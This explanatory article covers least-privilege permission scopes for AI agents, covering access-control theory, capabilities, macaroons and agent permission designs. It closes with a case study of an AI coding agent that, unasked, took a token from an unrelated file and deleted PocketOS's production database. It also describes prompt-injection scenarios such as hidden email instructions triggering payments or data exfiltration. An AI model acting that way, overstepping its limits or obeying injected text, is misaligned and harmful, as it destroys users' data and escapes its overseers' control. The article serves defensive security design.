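# Least-privilege permission scopes for AI agents: building them into applications and adding them later

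## What a permission scope is and how it limits an agent

A permission scope is a named bundle of permissions that a software service can attach to a credential. A credential is anything that proves to the service that a caller may act, such as a password, a key or an API token (a string that a program sends with each request). A permission is the right to perform one operation on one resource in one environment. An environment is a separate running copy of an application, such as the production copy that customers use or a staging copy for testing. A token that carries only the scope "read reservations" lets a program look up reservations and do nothing else.

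Services limited ordinary programs this way long before anyone connected language models to them. The limit matters more for an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. A programmer can read ordinary code and list the requests it will send, but an agent chooses its requests while it runs, based on the text it has read so far, some of which may come from strangers. What an agent can do therefore depends more on the credentials it can access than on its instructions. In April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of the company PocketOS using a token intended only for managing web addresses. Least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs, is a long-standing answer to this problem, and scopes are a common way to apply it.

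### One request, step by step

Suppose a hotel keeps its bookings in a web application. A guest writes to ask whether her stay can start on Saturday instead of Friday, and an agent handles the message.

The agent software sends the guest's message to the model with a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it accepts. The model replies with a structured block that names a tool, such as `update_reservation`, and gives the booking number and the new date. The booking doesn't change until the developer's code reads the block and performs the operation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's code runs every tool except a few, such as web search, that the AI company hosts itself. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange.

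Next, the agent software turns the block into a web request to the hotel application and adds the token in a header. The software gets the token from its own storage, so the model does not need to see it.

The hotel application then validates the token. It may look the token up in a record of issued tokens or, if the token is signed and contains its own permissions, check the signature. If the token is expired or invalid, the application rejects the request with a 401 error. A valid token identifies the calling account, but not who sent the request. Most API tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who has the string can use it as its owner could.

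*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication (who is calling) from authorization (whether policy allows the action), and points out that an agent can hold a valid token that doesn't cover its request. The application therefore works out which permission the request needs, here "update reservations in production", and checks whether the token's scopes include it. If they do, the application moves the booking to Saturday; otherwise, it returns a 403 code and leaves the booking unchanged. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification (2026), the refusal includes the error `insufficient_scope` and identifies `files:write` as the scope the caller lacks.

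Either way, the agent software returns the outcome to the model as more text. The model might then write to the guest, try another tool, or prompt the software to request a token with broader permissions. The system allows such requests by design, and when the agent acts for a user, the user normally has to approve them.

The application checks each request by comparing the permission it needs with the token's scopes. The model's reasoning doesn't affect this check, so the same request with the same token gets the same answer whether the model understood the guest, misread the message, or followed an instruction that somebody had hidden in it (an attack called prompt injection). An agent with permission to update reservations can therefore still move the wrong guest's booking, because the check doesn't assess whether a permitted action is sensible.

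### Why a rule in the prompt works differently

A developer who never wants the agent to cancel a booking could write that rule into its prompt. The model then reads the rule as text, alongside the guest's message and everything else in its input, and the rule works only as long as the model follows it. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement.

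Putting the policy in an agent's prompt does help. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 with tools in simulated applications. Another model wrote the user requests, half of them aimed at a call that would break the application's policy. In these hostile episodes, the agent carried out a forbidden call 98 to 99% of the time without the policy in its prompt and 13 to 15% of the time with it. With the policy, the agent also turned down about 9% of legitimate requests. A developer with no other control should certainly include the policy in the prompt, but failing in about one in seven hostile episodes is a poor rate when the action can't be undone.

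A scope would not have caught all of those failures. Every violating call in the test set used a tool that the policy permitted, but broke a rule about the call's arguments, target or circumstances. For example, a token that merely allows transfers would not have stopped a transfer above the allowed amount. Some of the rules, such as the one that confines users to their own records, are easy to express as narrower permissions. A rule that two people must approve an action needs a different kind of check.

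*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested such a check. It turned written company policies into fixed rules that a small program applies to every tool call before it runs, without using a language model to decide. On simulated airline tasks, the share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). On retail tasks, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The agent ran on a fairly small open model, and the airline baseline is only 36.8% under a more lenient reading of the rule that customers must confirm changes, so the starting figures are weak evidence about the best current models. The large drop is the relevant result here because the program, like a scope check, sits outside the model.

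A check that applies rules without interpreting them also enforces mistaken rules. When Yu and colleagues had a model extract the rules automatically, it turned the clause "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user had logged in. This included the two lookup tools that perform the login, so no conversation could get past that rule. They had to add a verification step to catch such rules.

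Where the check happens outside the model also matters. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, enforces its permission rules in software, regardless of the prompt. But its rules for shell commands match the text of the command, and Anthropic warns that a rule blocking commands that begin with `git push` does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. A check at the receiving service doesn't have this weakness, because every form of the command sends a request to that service. Microsoft advises each service to check permissions again on every call rather than assume the agent software has done so.

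### OAuth, service accounts, roles and MCP

OAuth is the standard that lets users grant an application limited access to an account without sharing a password. Before OAuth, users typed their passwords into the application, which could then do everything they could, and they could revoke its access only by changing the password. Under OAuth, the user approves the request at the service itself, which issues a token with particular scopes. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2025) gives the example of an application that only needs to read a user's data, so it requests a read-only scope and receives a token that cannot change anything. OAuth leaves each service to define its own scopes, so a token can be only as narrow as those scopes allow. If the hotel application offers only a "full access" scope, the agent's developer cannot request narrower access.

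A service account is an identity that belongs to a program, such as a nightly backup job, rather than to a person. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) explain in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that an agent can either borrow authority from the user it is helping or act under its own identity. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity with a named human owner instead of reusing an existing service account. When several agents share one secret, it is hard to tell which of them did what and slow to revoke one agent's access.

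Unlike a scope, which is attached to a token, a role is attached to an identity. A hotel might define a "front desk" role with all the permissions a receptionist needs and give it to each new receptionist. In a typical design, a request succeeds only if the role and the token's scopes both allow it. Roles for people tend to be broad because they have to cover everything a person does in the job, so an agent that inherits the front desk role to change one date gets all of a receptionist's permissions. Microsoft suggests designing agents' roles around single tasks instead, such as "Create a draft ticket".

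The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for agents to find and call the tools that a service offers. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* compares it to USB-C. The agent software requests a list of tools from an MCP server, the model selects one, the software sends the call, and the server returns the result. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement in July reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification, a server may show each caller only the tools that the caller's scopes permit. However, authorization is optional in MCP, and a server that runs on the user's own machine should take its credentials from the environment on that machine. MCP standardizes how an agent requests an action, but how much the agent may do still depends on the credentials behind the tools.

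### Four ways to narrow a token

"Domain" has two meanings in this field. A business domain is one area of an application's work and data, such as payments or reservations. A web domain is an internet address such as example.com. OpenAI's guide uses the business sense when it suggests grouping tools "by domain, such as crm, billing, or shipping", while a Claude Code rule that contains `domain:github.com` refers to a web domain. The PocketOS token was also for managing web domains. From here on, "domain" alone means a business domain, and a domain-level scope is a scope limited to one business domain.

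A token narrowed by domain and operation can, for instance, read and update reservations but not access payments. The operations are usually some version of read, create, update and delete. OpenAI's grouping of tools helps the model find the right tool but does not narrow the token's permissions.

A token can also be limited to specific resources, such as one hotel in a chain or even one booking. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. One common type of token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools and access to that repository.

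A scope can also limit an agent to one environment. An agent testing a new booking form needs the staging copy, and a token that works only there keeps it from damaging the live data even if it confuses the two. Telling the agent that it is working in staging does not protect the live data if its token also works in production. For the limit to work, the service has to tell its environments apart when it checks a token.

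Permissions can also be limited in time. Hardt and colleagues describe access tokens as short-lived, so that a leaked one does less damage, and Microsoft suggests that an agent keep a minimal role and receive extra permissions only while a step of the work requires them. Expiry works well against forgotten and stolen tokens, but it helps much less with an agent that goes wrong mid-task, because the token is still valid and deleting a database takes seconds.

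### Counting the excess

Parkinson and colleagues treat permissions as a set, which makes it possible to say exactly how far an agent's access exceeds its task. Effective authority is everything an agent can cause to happen with all the credentials it can reach, including those never meant for it. If an agent can reach credentials c₁ to cₙ, and P(c) is the set of permissions that credential c carries, its effective authority is

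E = P(c₁) ∪ P(c₂) ∪ … ∪ P(cₙ).

Let N be the set of permissions that the current task needs. Excess authority is E \ N, the permissions in E that the task does not need. N \ E is the set of permissions that the task needs but the agent lacks, and the task will fail unless this set is empty. A good token therefore leaves both sets empty.

Suppose the hotel application has five domains (reservations, payments, guests, rooms and staff), four operations (read, create, update and delete) and two environments (production and staging). If each domain's data counts as a single resource, there are 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 permissions. Moving a booking requires three of them, all in production: read reservations, update reservations, and read rooms to see which are free on Saturday.

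| Token | Permissions it carries | Excess for moving a booking |
|---|---|---|
| Account-wide | 40 | 37 |
| Production only | 20 | 17 |
| Reservations and rooms in production, all operations | 8 | 5 |
| Custom, with the three needed permissions | 3 | 0 |

The account-wide token's 37 excess permissions include deleting payment records and editing staff files. The production-only token has 17, but this is a smaller improvement than it looks because the 20 permissions it drops are all in staging, where mistakes do the least harm. This count treats every permission equally, whether it allows an agent to read a list of test rooms or erase the live guest register. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weighting permissions, perhaps 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, but they present these weights as a convention, not as a measure of likely harm.

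The last row shows zero excess permissions for the custom token because the 40 permissions don't distinguish between individual bookings. The token can still change every booking in the hotel, although the guest asked about only one. If each booking counted as a separate resource, the token would have thousands of excess permissions.

The count also changes if the agent can reach a second credential. If the agent has the custom token but can also read a settings file where a developer left an account-wide token, its effective authority is the union of the two tokens' permissions, which is all 40. The excess is then 37 again, even if the agent has used only the custom token so far.

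## What access-control theory says scopes can and cannot prevent

The theory behind scopes comes from the 1970s, when many people shared one computer and designers had to stop one user's program from damaging another's files. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for such systems, four of which matter most for scopes.

Least privilege is the best known of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles. They recommended it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. Both reasons apply even when the program is not malicious.

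Complete mediation means the system checks every access to every object. Caching the result of an earlier check saves time, but a revoked token then keeps working until the system updates the cache.

Under fail-safe defaults, a system denies all access except what it lists as allowed. If the designer forgets an entry, a legitimate request fails and someone complains. A forgotten entry in a list of forbidden actions lets a bad request through, and perhaps nobody notices. Claude Code's rule against `git push` has this weakness.

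Psychological acceptability means that protection must be easy enough for people to routinely use correctly. This counts against making scopes as fine as possible, because a hotel manager who has to choose among 40 checkboxes may well tick them all.

### The confused deputy

A program can also do harm by using one of its permissions for the wrong purpose. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

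The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare wanted statistics on which language features people used, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX, which held both the statistics file and the company's billing file. One user typed the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX, the operating system permitted the write, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

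The check worked as designed, because the compiler did hold the permission. But the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own license, and it had no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Making it reject every file name in SYSX would have blocked users with legitimate access to that directory, and the other obvious fix, a list of sensitive files, would have needed an update whenever someone added one. Tymshare introduced a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

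Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object it names. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the debugging file instead of a file name, and the compiler has a separate ticket for the statistics file. A user who can't access the billing file has no ticket for it to give the compiler. Because each request includes the right to write to the file, the compiler doesn't have to determine whose authority applies.

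An agent can easily become a confused deputy. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to other agents) to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a request for a payment. The orchestrator forwards this request to a finance agent without indicating that the user authorized only reading. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can verify the caller but can't detect that the request came from a stranger's email.

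Capabilities would prevent this payment if the orchestrator received only a ticket to read the inbox and could pass on nothing more. They help less when one agent holds several tickets, because the model chooses which to use and a hostile email can influence that choice. Hardy's compiler would avoid this problem because its fixed code would always use the user's ticket for debugging output. Surapani and colleagues add that a ticket for an entire email service is still too broad. None of the agent frameworks they reviewed applies the capability approach end to end.

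### Passing on a narrower credential

To hand work to each other safely, agents need a way to pass on less authority than they have. Attenuation means that a holder can narrow what a credential permits before passing it on, but nobody can widen it again. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) showed how to build such a credential efficiently.

A macaroon is a token that carries a list of restrictions, called caveats. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or recover the key from the code. Suppose that a storage service has a secret key K and wants to give out access to numbered chunks of data. It picks a random identifier n and computes

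s₀ = HMAC(K, n).

The pair (n, s₀) is a macaroon for all the chunks. Its holder can restrict it to chunks 100 to 500, and then to reading only, by using each code as the key for the next:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "chunk ∈ {100..500}")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation == read").

The holder then passes on n, the two caveats and s₂, but keeps s₀ and s₁. When the service receives the macaroon with a request, it recomputes the chain from K, compares the result with s₂, and checks that the request satisfies both caveats. To drop the read-only caveat, a recipient would need s₁, which can't be computed from s₂ because of HMAC. Adding a looser caveat, such as chunks 1 to 1,000, doesn't widen access because every caveat must hold. If P(m) is the set of requests that macaroon m permits and R(c) is the set that satisfies caveat c, adding c to m produces a macaroon that permits P(m) ∩ R(c), which can't be larger than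 P(m).

The holder of a token can narrow it and pass it on without contacting the service. For example, a hotel-booking agent could make a token that works for one booking for ten minutes and give it to a helper. Birgisson and colleagues' design also allows caveats that require fresh proof from another service, such as proof that it has audited and approved the request.

A macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it within its caveats. The service must also be able to check each caveat. A caveat naming one booking is useless if the hotel application can't tell which booking a request concerns. And if the helper can read the agent's original token, the narrower one doesn't limit the helper.

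### The containment argument

These ideas together support a guarantee about agents. Let A be a set of permissions, and assume that:

- the service checks every request, by every route to its resources, against the permissions of the credential presented;
- every credential the agent can reach carries only permissions in A;
- no permission in A lets its holder obtain a permission outside A.

Then everything the agent does to those resources falls within A. At the start, the agent can reach nothing outside A. The service refuses any request that A doesn't cover, and the requests it allows give the agent no permission outside A. So the agent still can't reach anything outside A after any number of requests.

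The argument does not depend on what the model decides, so it applies equally to a model that misread its task, one that an attacker has hijacked, and one that pursues goals of its own. OpenAI's enterprise security guidance likewise requires authorization controls to remain effective "when agents are mistaken or misaligned". The argument would no longer hold if a language model did the checking. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a check that correctly refuses 99% of bad requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit.

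The assumption about reachable credentials is hard to establish in practice. Parkinson and colleagues make a similar assumption, that an agent can act only through the program that issues its credentials, and call it the most demanding one in their design. Tools may contain their own credentials, the servers behind them may keep old tokens, and other programs may act for the agent as confused deputies. Reviewing the token that a developer meant to give the agent therefore proves little unless somebody also inventories everything else the agent can reach.

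The assumption that A can't grow fails when a permission lets its holder create permissions. "Create an API token" and "edit a role" are obvious examples. "Deploy code" is a less obvious one, because the deployed code may run with the server's own credentials. In the hotel application, if staff records contain roles, a token that can update those records may be enough to obtain all 40 permissions.

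To find out how far a set of permissions A can grow, an analyst can start with A, add every permission its holder could obtain, and repeat until nothing new appears. With a fixed list of 40 permissions and grants that never remove any, this takes at most 40 rounds. But most real applications also let people create accounts, tokens and resources, so the number of possible permissions can grow without limit.

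### No general test for leaks

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies whether a single procedure could determine, for any permission system, whether a right can leak. Its model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or a running program) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to that object. Commands change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, takes a fixed series of steps, each of which adds or removes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, a command can let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

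A starting table is unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can put that right into a cell that didn't have it. An owner who shares a file on purpose also adds a right to a new cell, so the analyst should first remove trusted subjects from the table.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can answer this question for every system. Their proof builds a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols along a tape, out of permissions:

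- Each subject represents one square of the tape, and a right that the subject holds over itself records the symbol written there.
- Another right marks where the machine is reading and what state it is in.
- Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order.
- Commands imitate the machine's moves, and creating a subject adds a new square.

A particular right leaks exactly when the Turing machine reaches its final state. No procedure can decide for every Turing machine whether that will happen, so none can decide in every case whether a right will leak.

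This result doesn't hold for some restricted systems. If every command takes a single step, a procedure exists, because no command can both create a subject and give it rights. Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. Even creating a file normally takes two steps, one to make the file and one to record its owner. A procedure also exists if no command creates anything, since a table that can't grow has only finitely many states. But the problem is then PSPACE-complete, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table.

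An engineer can still prove that one particular system is safe, as the theorem's three authors pointed out. For an agent, the easiest system to analyse is one in which none of the agent's permissions allow it to change the table. If the people who can change the table grant the agent nothing more, its current permissions are all it will ever have. This is a good reason to exclude token creation, role editing and user invitations from an agent's scopes, even when those tasks look routine.

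### Harm within the permitted set

Even when all the assumptions hold, the containment argument only confines the agent to A. An agent with a valid payment permission can still pay the wrong person. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) describe a method that hides risky tools until the task needs them and a trusted step has authorized their use. They acknowledge that it doesn't prevent misuse after valid authorization or wrong arguments to an authorized tool. It also stops protecting against prompt injection if text in an email can forge the authorization, for example by marking a recipient as confirmed.

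Separation of privilege, another of the 1975 principles, helps here by requiring two keys, which different people or programs can hold. An agent could then prepare a payment that only a person can release.

Some of the worst harm comes from combining permissions that each seem modest, so a reviewer who approves them separately could easily miss the danger. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally all at once. A prompt injection in the untrusted content can then make the agent collect the private data and send it out. Willison's example is GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues filed by anyone, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that can make the private data public.

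They are also easy to undercount. Willison notes that any tool that can make a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image. A tool for reading web pages can therefore both bring in untrusted content and leak data through the addresses it requests, although a developer might reasonably label it "read-only".

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

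- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

The hotel agent has all three, because it reads a guest's message, looks up reservations and changes one. It breaks the rule even with the custom token, which carries no excess permissions, so giving an agent only what its task needs doesn't ensure a safe combination.

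Revoking a permission partway through a session may not help either, because private data the agent has already read stays in the model's context. Parkinson and colleagues therefore treat a session as still having a property until the software discards that context. In their design, a task that needs all three properties requires either the owner's approval for each use or a trusted step that cleans the material and hands it to a separate session.

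The Rule of Two only addresses prompt injection. Meta's diagram of the rule labels every pair of properties "Safe", but that word is too strong for an agent that never reads outside text, because the agent can still delete a production database by mistake.

Permissions can also combine across agents. Suppose one hotel agent reads guests' emails and writes notes on their bookings, while another reads those notes and issues refunds. The first agent has no payment permission, but it can copy an instruction hidden in an email into a note that the second agent reads. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) models this as a graph. An arrow runs from agent U to agent V if U can write something that V reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that the pair's permissions span enough of the organization to pass a threshold set by its security staff. Each agent's exposure then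 includes the permissions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. Parisel presents this as a conservative screen, since an arrow shows that U can influence V but not that U can make V do anything in particular. The screen would still flag the two hotel agents for review, while checking each agent's token separately would not.

### When the task isn't known in advance

A more basic objection is that "the permissions its task needs" may not be well defined for a general-purpose agent. A phone app has a fixed purpose, so its developer can list its permissions before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. Nobody could have written this policy before the user gave the task, and the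 agent needs a different one when the user next asks for a summary of the issue.

Software could work out a new policy for each task, but by then the agent's context may contain text from strangers, which could influence the policy. Clearing the context first is safer, but the agent then loses what it has learned. In the notation for excess authority, E \ N, the objection is that N, the authority the task needs, isn't known when someone has to issue the token and may change while the agent works.

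Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege in reply. The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can request more within an envelope that its owner sets in advance. A ceiling prevents it from ever completing a combination that the organization has forbidden, such as the three properties in the Rule of Two. A separate program, the issuer, enforces these limits and grants each extra permission as a temporary lease. In their example settings, a lease can last up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing.

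Each lease uses part of a budget that refills over time. More powerful permissions and repeated requests use more of it. If the session already has a share φ of the properties in a forbidden combination, the issuer multiplies the amount deducted by 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.5 with one property out of three and 3 with two. The issuer refuses any lease that would add the third. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws every extra permission.

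This limits how much extra authority the agent can hold over time. Let e(t) be the total weight of its extra permissions at time t, b the budget at time t₀, r the refill rate, and Δ any top-ups that the owner approves. Then

∫ e(t) dt ≤ b + r(t₁ − t₀) + Δ,

where the integral runs from t₀ to t₁. Apart from a small overshoot while the issuer withdraws permissions, the bound holds whatever the model does, as long as the agent has no route around the issuer.

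Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the design with a short simulation, using settings they chose for the purpose. In it, a coding agent receives a hidden instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. The agent gains read access to eight of the user's 48 private repositories before the budget stops it from adding more. It also tries twice to open a public pull request, but the ceiling blocks both attempts, so none of the code gets out. They haven't yet tested the design with a real agent.

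The proposal deals well with needs that emerge during a task, because nobody has to know N exactly when the agent starts. But someone still has to set the envelope and the ceiling in advance, and a strict ceiling blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository. The budget limits how long an agent holds a permission but not how much harm it can do in that time. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend that the ceiling forbid irreversible actions or that each one require approval.

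## How an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database with an over-broad token

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies and other rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its production database on Railway, which hosts applications for other businesses. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted that database in nine seconds with one request to Railway.

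PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, blaming both Railway and the maker of the agent. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave his company's side soon afterwards in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The accounts agree about the request but not about what Railway's tokens could do. Neither is an independent investigation, and PocketOS and Railway both had reputations to protect.

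Crane's timeline puts the deletion on Friday 24 April. Crane wrote on a Saturday that it happened "yesterday afternoon", and placed it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives 24 April. Some reports, including *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), give 25 April, which is probably the date of Crane's post.

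### From a staging error to a production deletion

The agent was part of Cursor, an AI coding tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch (Crane doesn't say which credentials). Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk where a Railway service keeps its data.

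The agent needed a Railway API token to delete a volume. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token so that Railway's command-line tool could add and remove web domains for PocketOS's services.

The agent then used `curl`, a program for sending web requests, to call Railway's API with the token in the header. The request body contained one operation, `volumeDelete`, and the ID of one volume, but no environment. Railway checked the token, which covered the operation, and deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

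Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, as it stood ten days before the incident, distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment. The agent's request named a volume but no environment, so it may have affected more than staging, which somebody working only in staging wouldn't expect. Neither account makes clear whether staging and production shared this volume or the agent used the wrong ID.

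Railway's permission check worked as designed, but the containment argument's assumption about which credentials an agent can reach was wrong. The agent's task in staging needed no authority over production data, but a token in a forgotten file gave it all the authority of the account that had issued the token.

### The backups that seemed lost

The volume's backups disappeared along with it. Crane said this happened because Railway stored backups in the same volume as the data, and he cited a line in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, doubted that the backups were literally in the same volume. However, Railway's *Backups* describes them as incremental and "Copy-on-Write", so a backup shares unchanged data with the volume rather than being a separate full copy. Either way, a customer who deleted the volume could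 no longer see any backups to restore.

PocketOS restored its database from its newest usable backup, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental vehicles from businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and the records of Stripe, a payment company. Some of PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them.

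Railway eventually recovered the data, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab says Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, whether or not the customer has set up backups. The API call had also deleted the records of the ordinary backups, so they looked unavailable in Railway's interface. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had confirmed the recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The data was missing for about three days, and reports that describe it as permanently lost are out of date.

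Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake, but only in its dashboard. When a customer deleted a volume there, Railway kept it for 48 hours and emailed a link to restore it. Deletions through the API took effect immediately.

Another customer had run into this difference eleven days earlier. On 13 April, antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that two volumes were attached at the same location. The customer reported calling `volumeDelete` to remove one and picking the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the API bypassed the 48-hour window, and the thread records no recovery. The customer doesn't mention an agent and did intend to delete a volume, so a narrower token would have helped only if it had excluded the volume with the live data. A delay before the deletion became final would have helped in both cases.

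### What Railway's tokens could limit

Crane claims that Railway's tokens have no limits by operation, environment or resource and that "every token is effectively root", meaning that each one works like an all-powerful administrator account. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered four levels of access:

- An account token covers everything its owner can do in every workspace. A workspace is an organization's area on Railway and contains its projects.
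- A workspace token covers one workspace.
- A project token covers one environment in one project.
- OAuth lets a user grant a third-party application access to chosen workspaces or projects.

The PocketOS token was an account token, the broadest of these. Crane's claim was true of that token but not of all tokens, because a project token is limited to one environment. This limit already existed when shubhankartrivedi asked about it in an older support thread, *Railway CLI token*, and learned that a project token can't switch to another environment.

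Crane was right about operations. A Daily WTF writer went through the steps of creating a project token, found no way to choose what it could do, and concluded that a token for changing web address settings in production could also delete production volumes. The article doesn't describe a trial deletion, but Railway's *Public API*, which documents the token types, lists no limit by operation that would prevent one.

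The next table shows how each level would have handled the agent's request, assuming that a workspace administrator created the token and that the volume belonged to production.

| Access level | Would it have stopped the deletion? | What it allows in production |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | No | Everything its owner can do |
| Workspace token | No | Everything in the workspace |
| Project token for production | No | Everything in that environment |
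| Project token for staging | Yes | Nothing |
| OAuth, workspace administrator | No | Everything an administrator can do |
| OAuth, workspace member | Yes | Changing settings and variables, creating services |
| Web domains only (not offered) | Yes | Adding and removing web domains |

The row for OAuth members is inferred from two pages of current documentation and was not tested. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* ties each OAuth scope to a role, and its *Workspaces* allows administrators but not members to delete volumes. Members already lacked that permission a week before the incident, according to the role descriptions in Railway's *Feedback*. So Railway did have a way to prevent a program from deleting volumes. But it designed OAuth for applications that act for other people, and a small company with a script for web domains would have had little reason to consider using it.

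PocketOS could also have invited a second user as an ordinary member and created the token from that account. A reply to mariocodesforfun in *API Token Read Only Access* says that a token should inherit the role of the user who creates it, so Railway should have refused `volumeDelete` from that token. The token could still have deleted production's variables, which hold settings and passwords, and losing those alone can take a service down.

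Abdelwahab writes that "the right scope existed" for PocketOS's purpose, presumably meaning a workspace or project token. This is doubtful because, as the table shows, either token would have had access to the production volume if it had access to the production services. A project token might also have been unable to do the job. In the support thread *Railway CLI returns "Unauthorized" on add --repo and domain*, a user can deploy code but can't attach a web domain from the command line. Someone replies with a guess that a project token is the cause, but nobody from Railway confirms it. If the guess is correct, anyone with PocketOS's task would have needed a broader token to do it with Railway's command-line tool.

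### Why an environment limit was not enough

The token was meant to add and remove web domains for live services. Limiting it to one environment could not have allowed that work while blocking the deletion, because the web domains and the volume both belonged to production.

Limiting the token to one of the four usual operations (create, read, update and delete) wouldn't have worked either. The token needed delete permission to remove web domains, and a general delete permission would have included the volume. A read-only token would have protected the database but couldn't have been used to manage web domains.

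The token needed a permission that specified both the operation and what it applied to, such as "delete a web domain". Railway could offer this by letting customers choose individual API operations for each token, so they could leave out `volumeDelete`. It could also define scopes by business domain, which might be networking, storage, deployments and billing. A networking scope would include slightly more than PocketOS needed, but it wouldn't include volumes. An agent that found such a token could still have removed PocketOS's web domains and taken its sites offline. That would be a serious failure, but normally much easier to reverse than a deleted database.

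It is less certain that a narrower token would have saved the database. The agent was already searching files for credentials, and it might have looked for another credential after a refusal. Researchers have studied this tendency in experiments. Neither account lists what else the agent could have found on the machine. If a developer's Railway login was also stored there, narrowing one token would have barely reduced what the agent could do.

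The incident shows that this chain of events can happen with widely used commercial tools and no attacker. One case can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many other agents had access to an account token that week and didn't use it. The incident also can't show which safeguard matters most, because several were missing at once.

### The dispute over responsibility

Crane's first complaint against Railway is that the page for creating the token gave no warning that the token could delete volumes. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored it otherwise. Crane also objects that the API required no confirmation, that the backups were deleted with the data, and that Railway had no answer about recovery for more than a day. The day before the deletion, Railway had been promoting an MCP server to people who use AI agents, and Crane argues that the server uses the same weak authorization.

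The complaint about the MCP server is the least relevant to this incident, because the agent called the API directly. Abdelwahab says the MCP server uses short-lived tokens, leaves none on disk, and lets users choose which workspaces and projects to share. He also says its fixed set of tools makes it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent that can run shell commands and find a token on disk doesn't have to use the MCP server.

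The Daily WTF is sceptical of confirmations. It notes that most cloud companies treat a valid credential as enough proof of intent, since scripts have to run without a person present. A prompt to type the volume's name wouldn't stop an agent that can type. Crane's proposal is better because it asks for a confirmation, for example by text message or email, that an agent can't complete. This would still break scripts that delete volumes for good reasons, unless Railway let their owners opt out.

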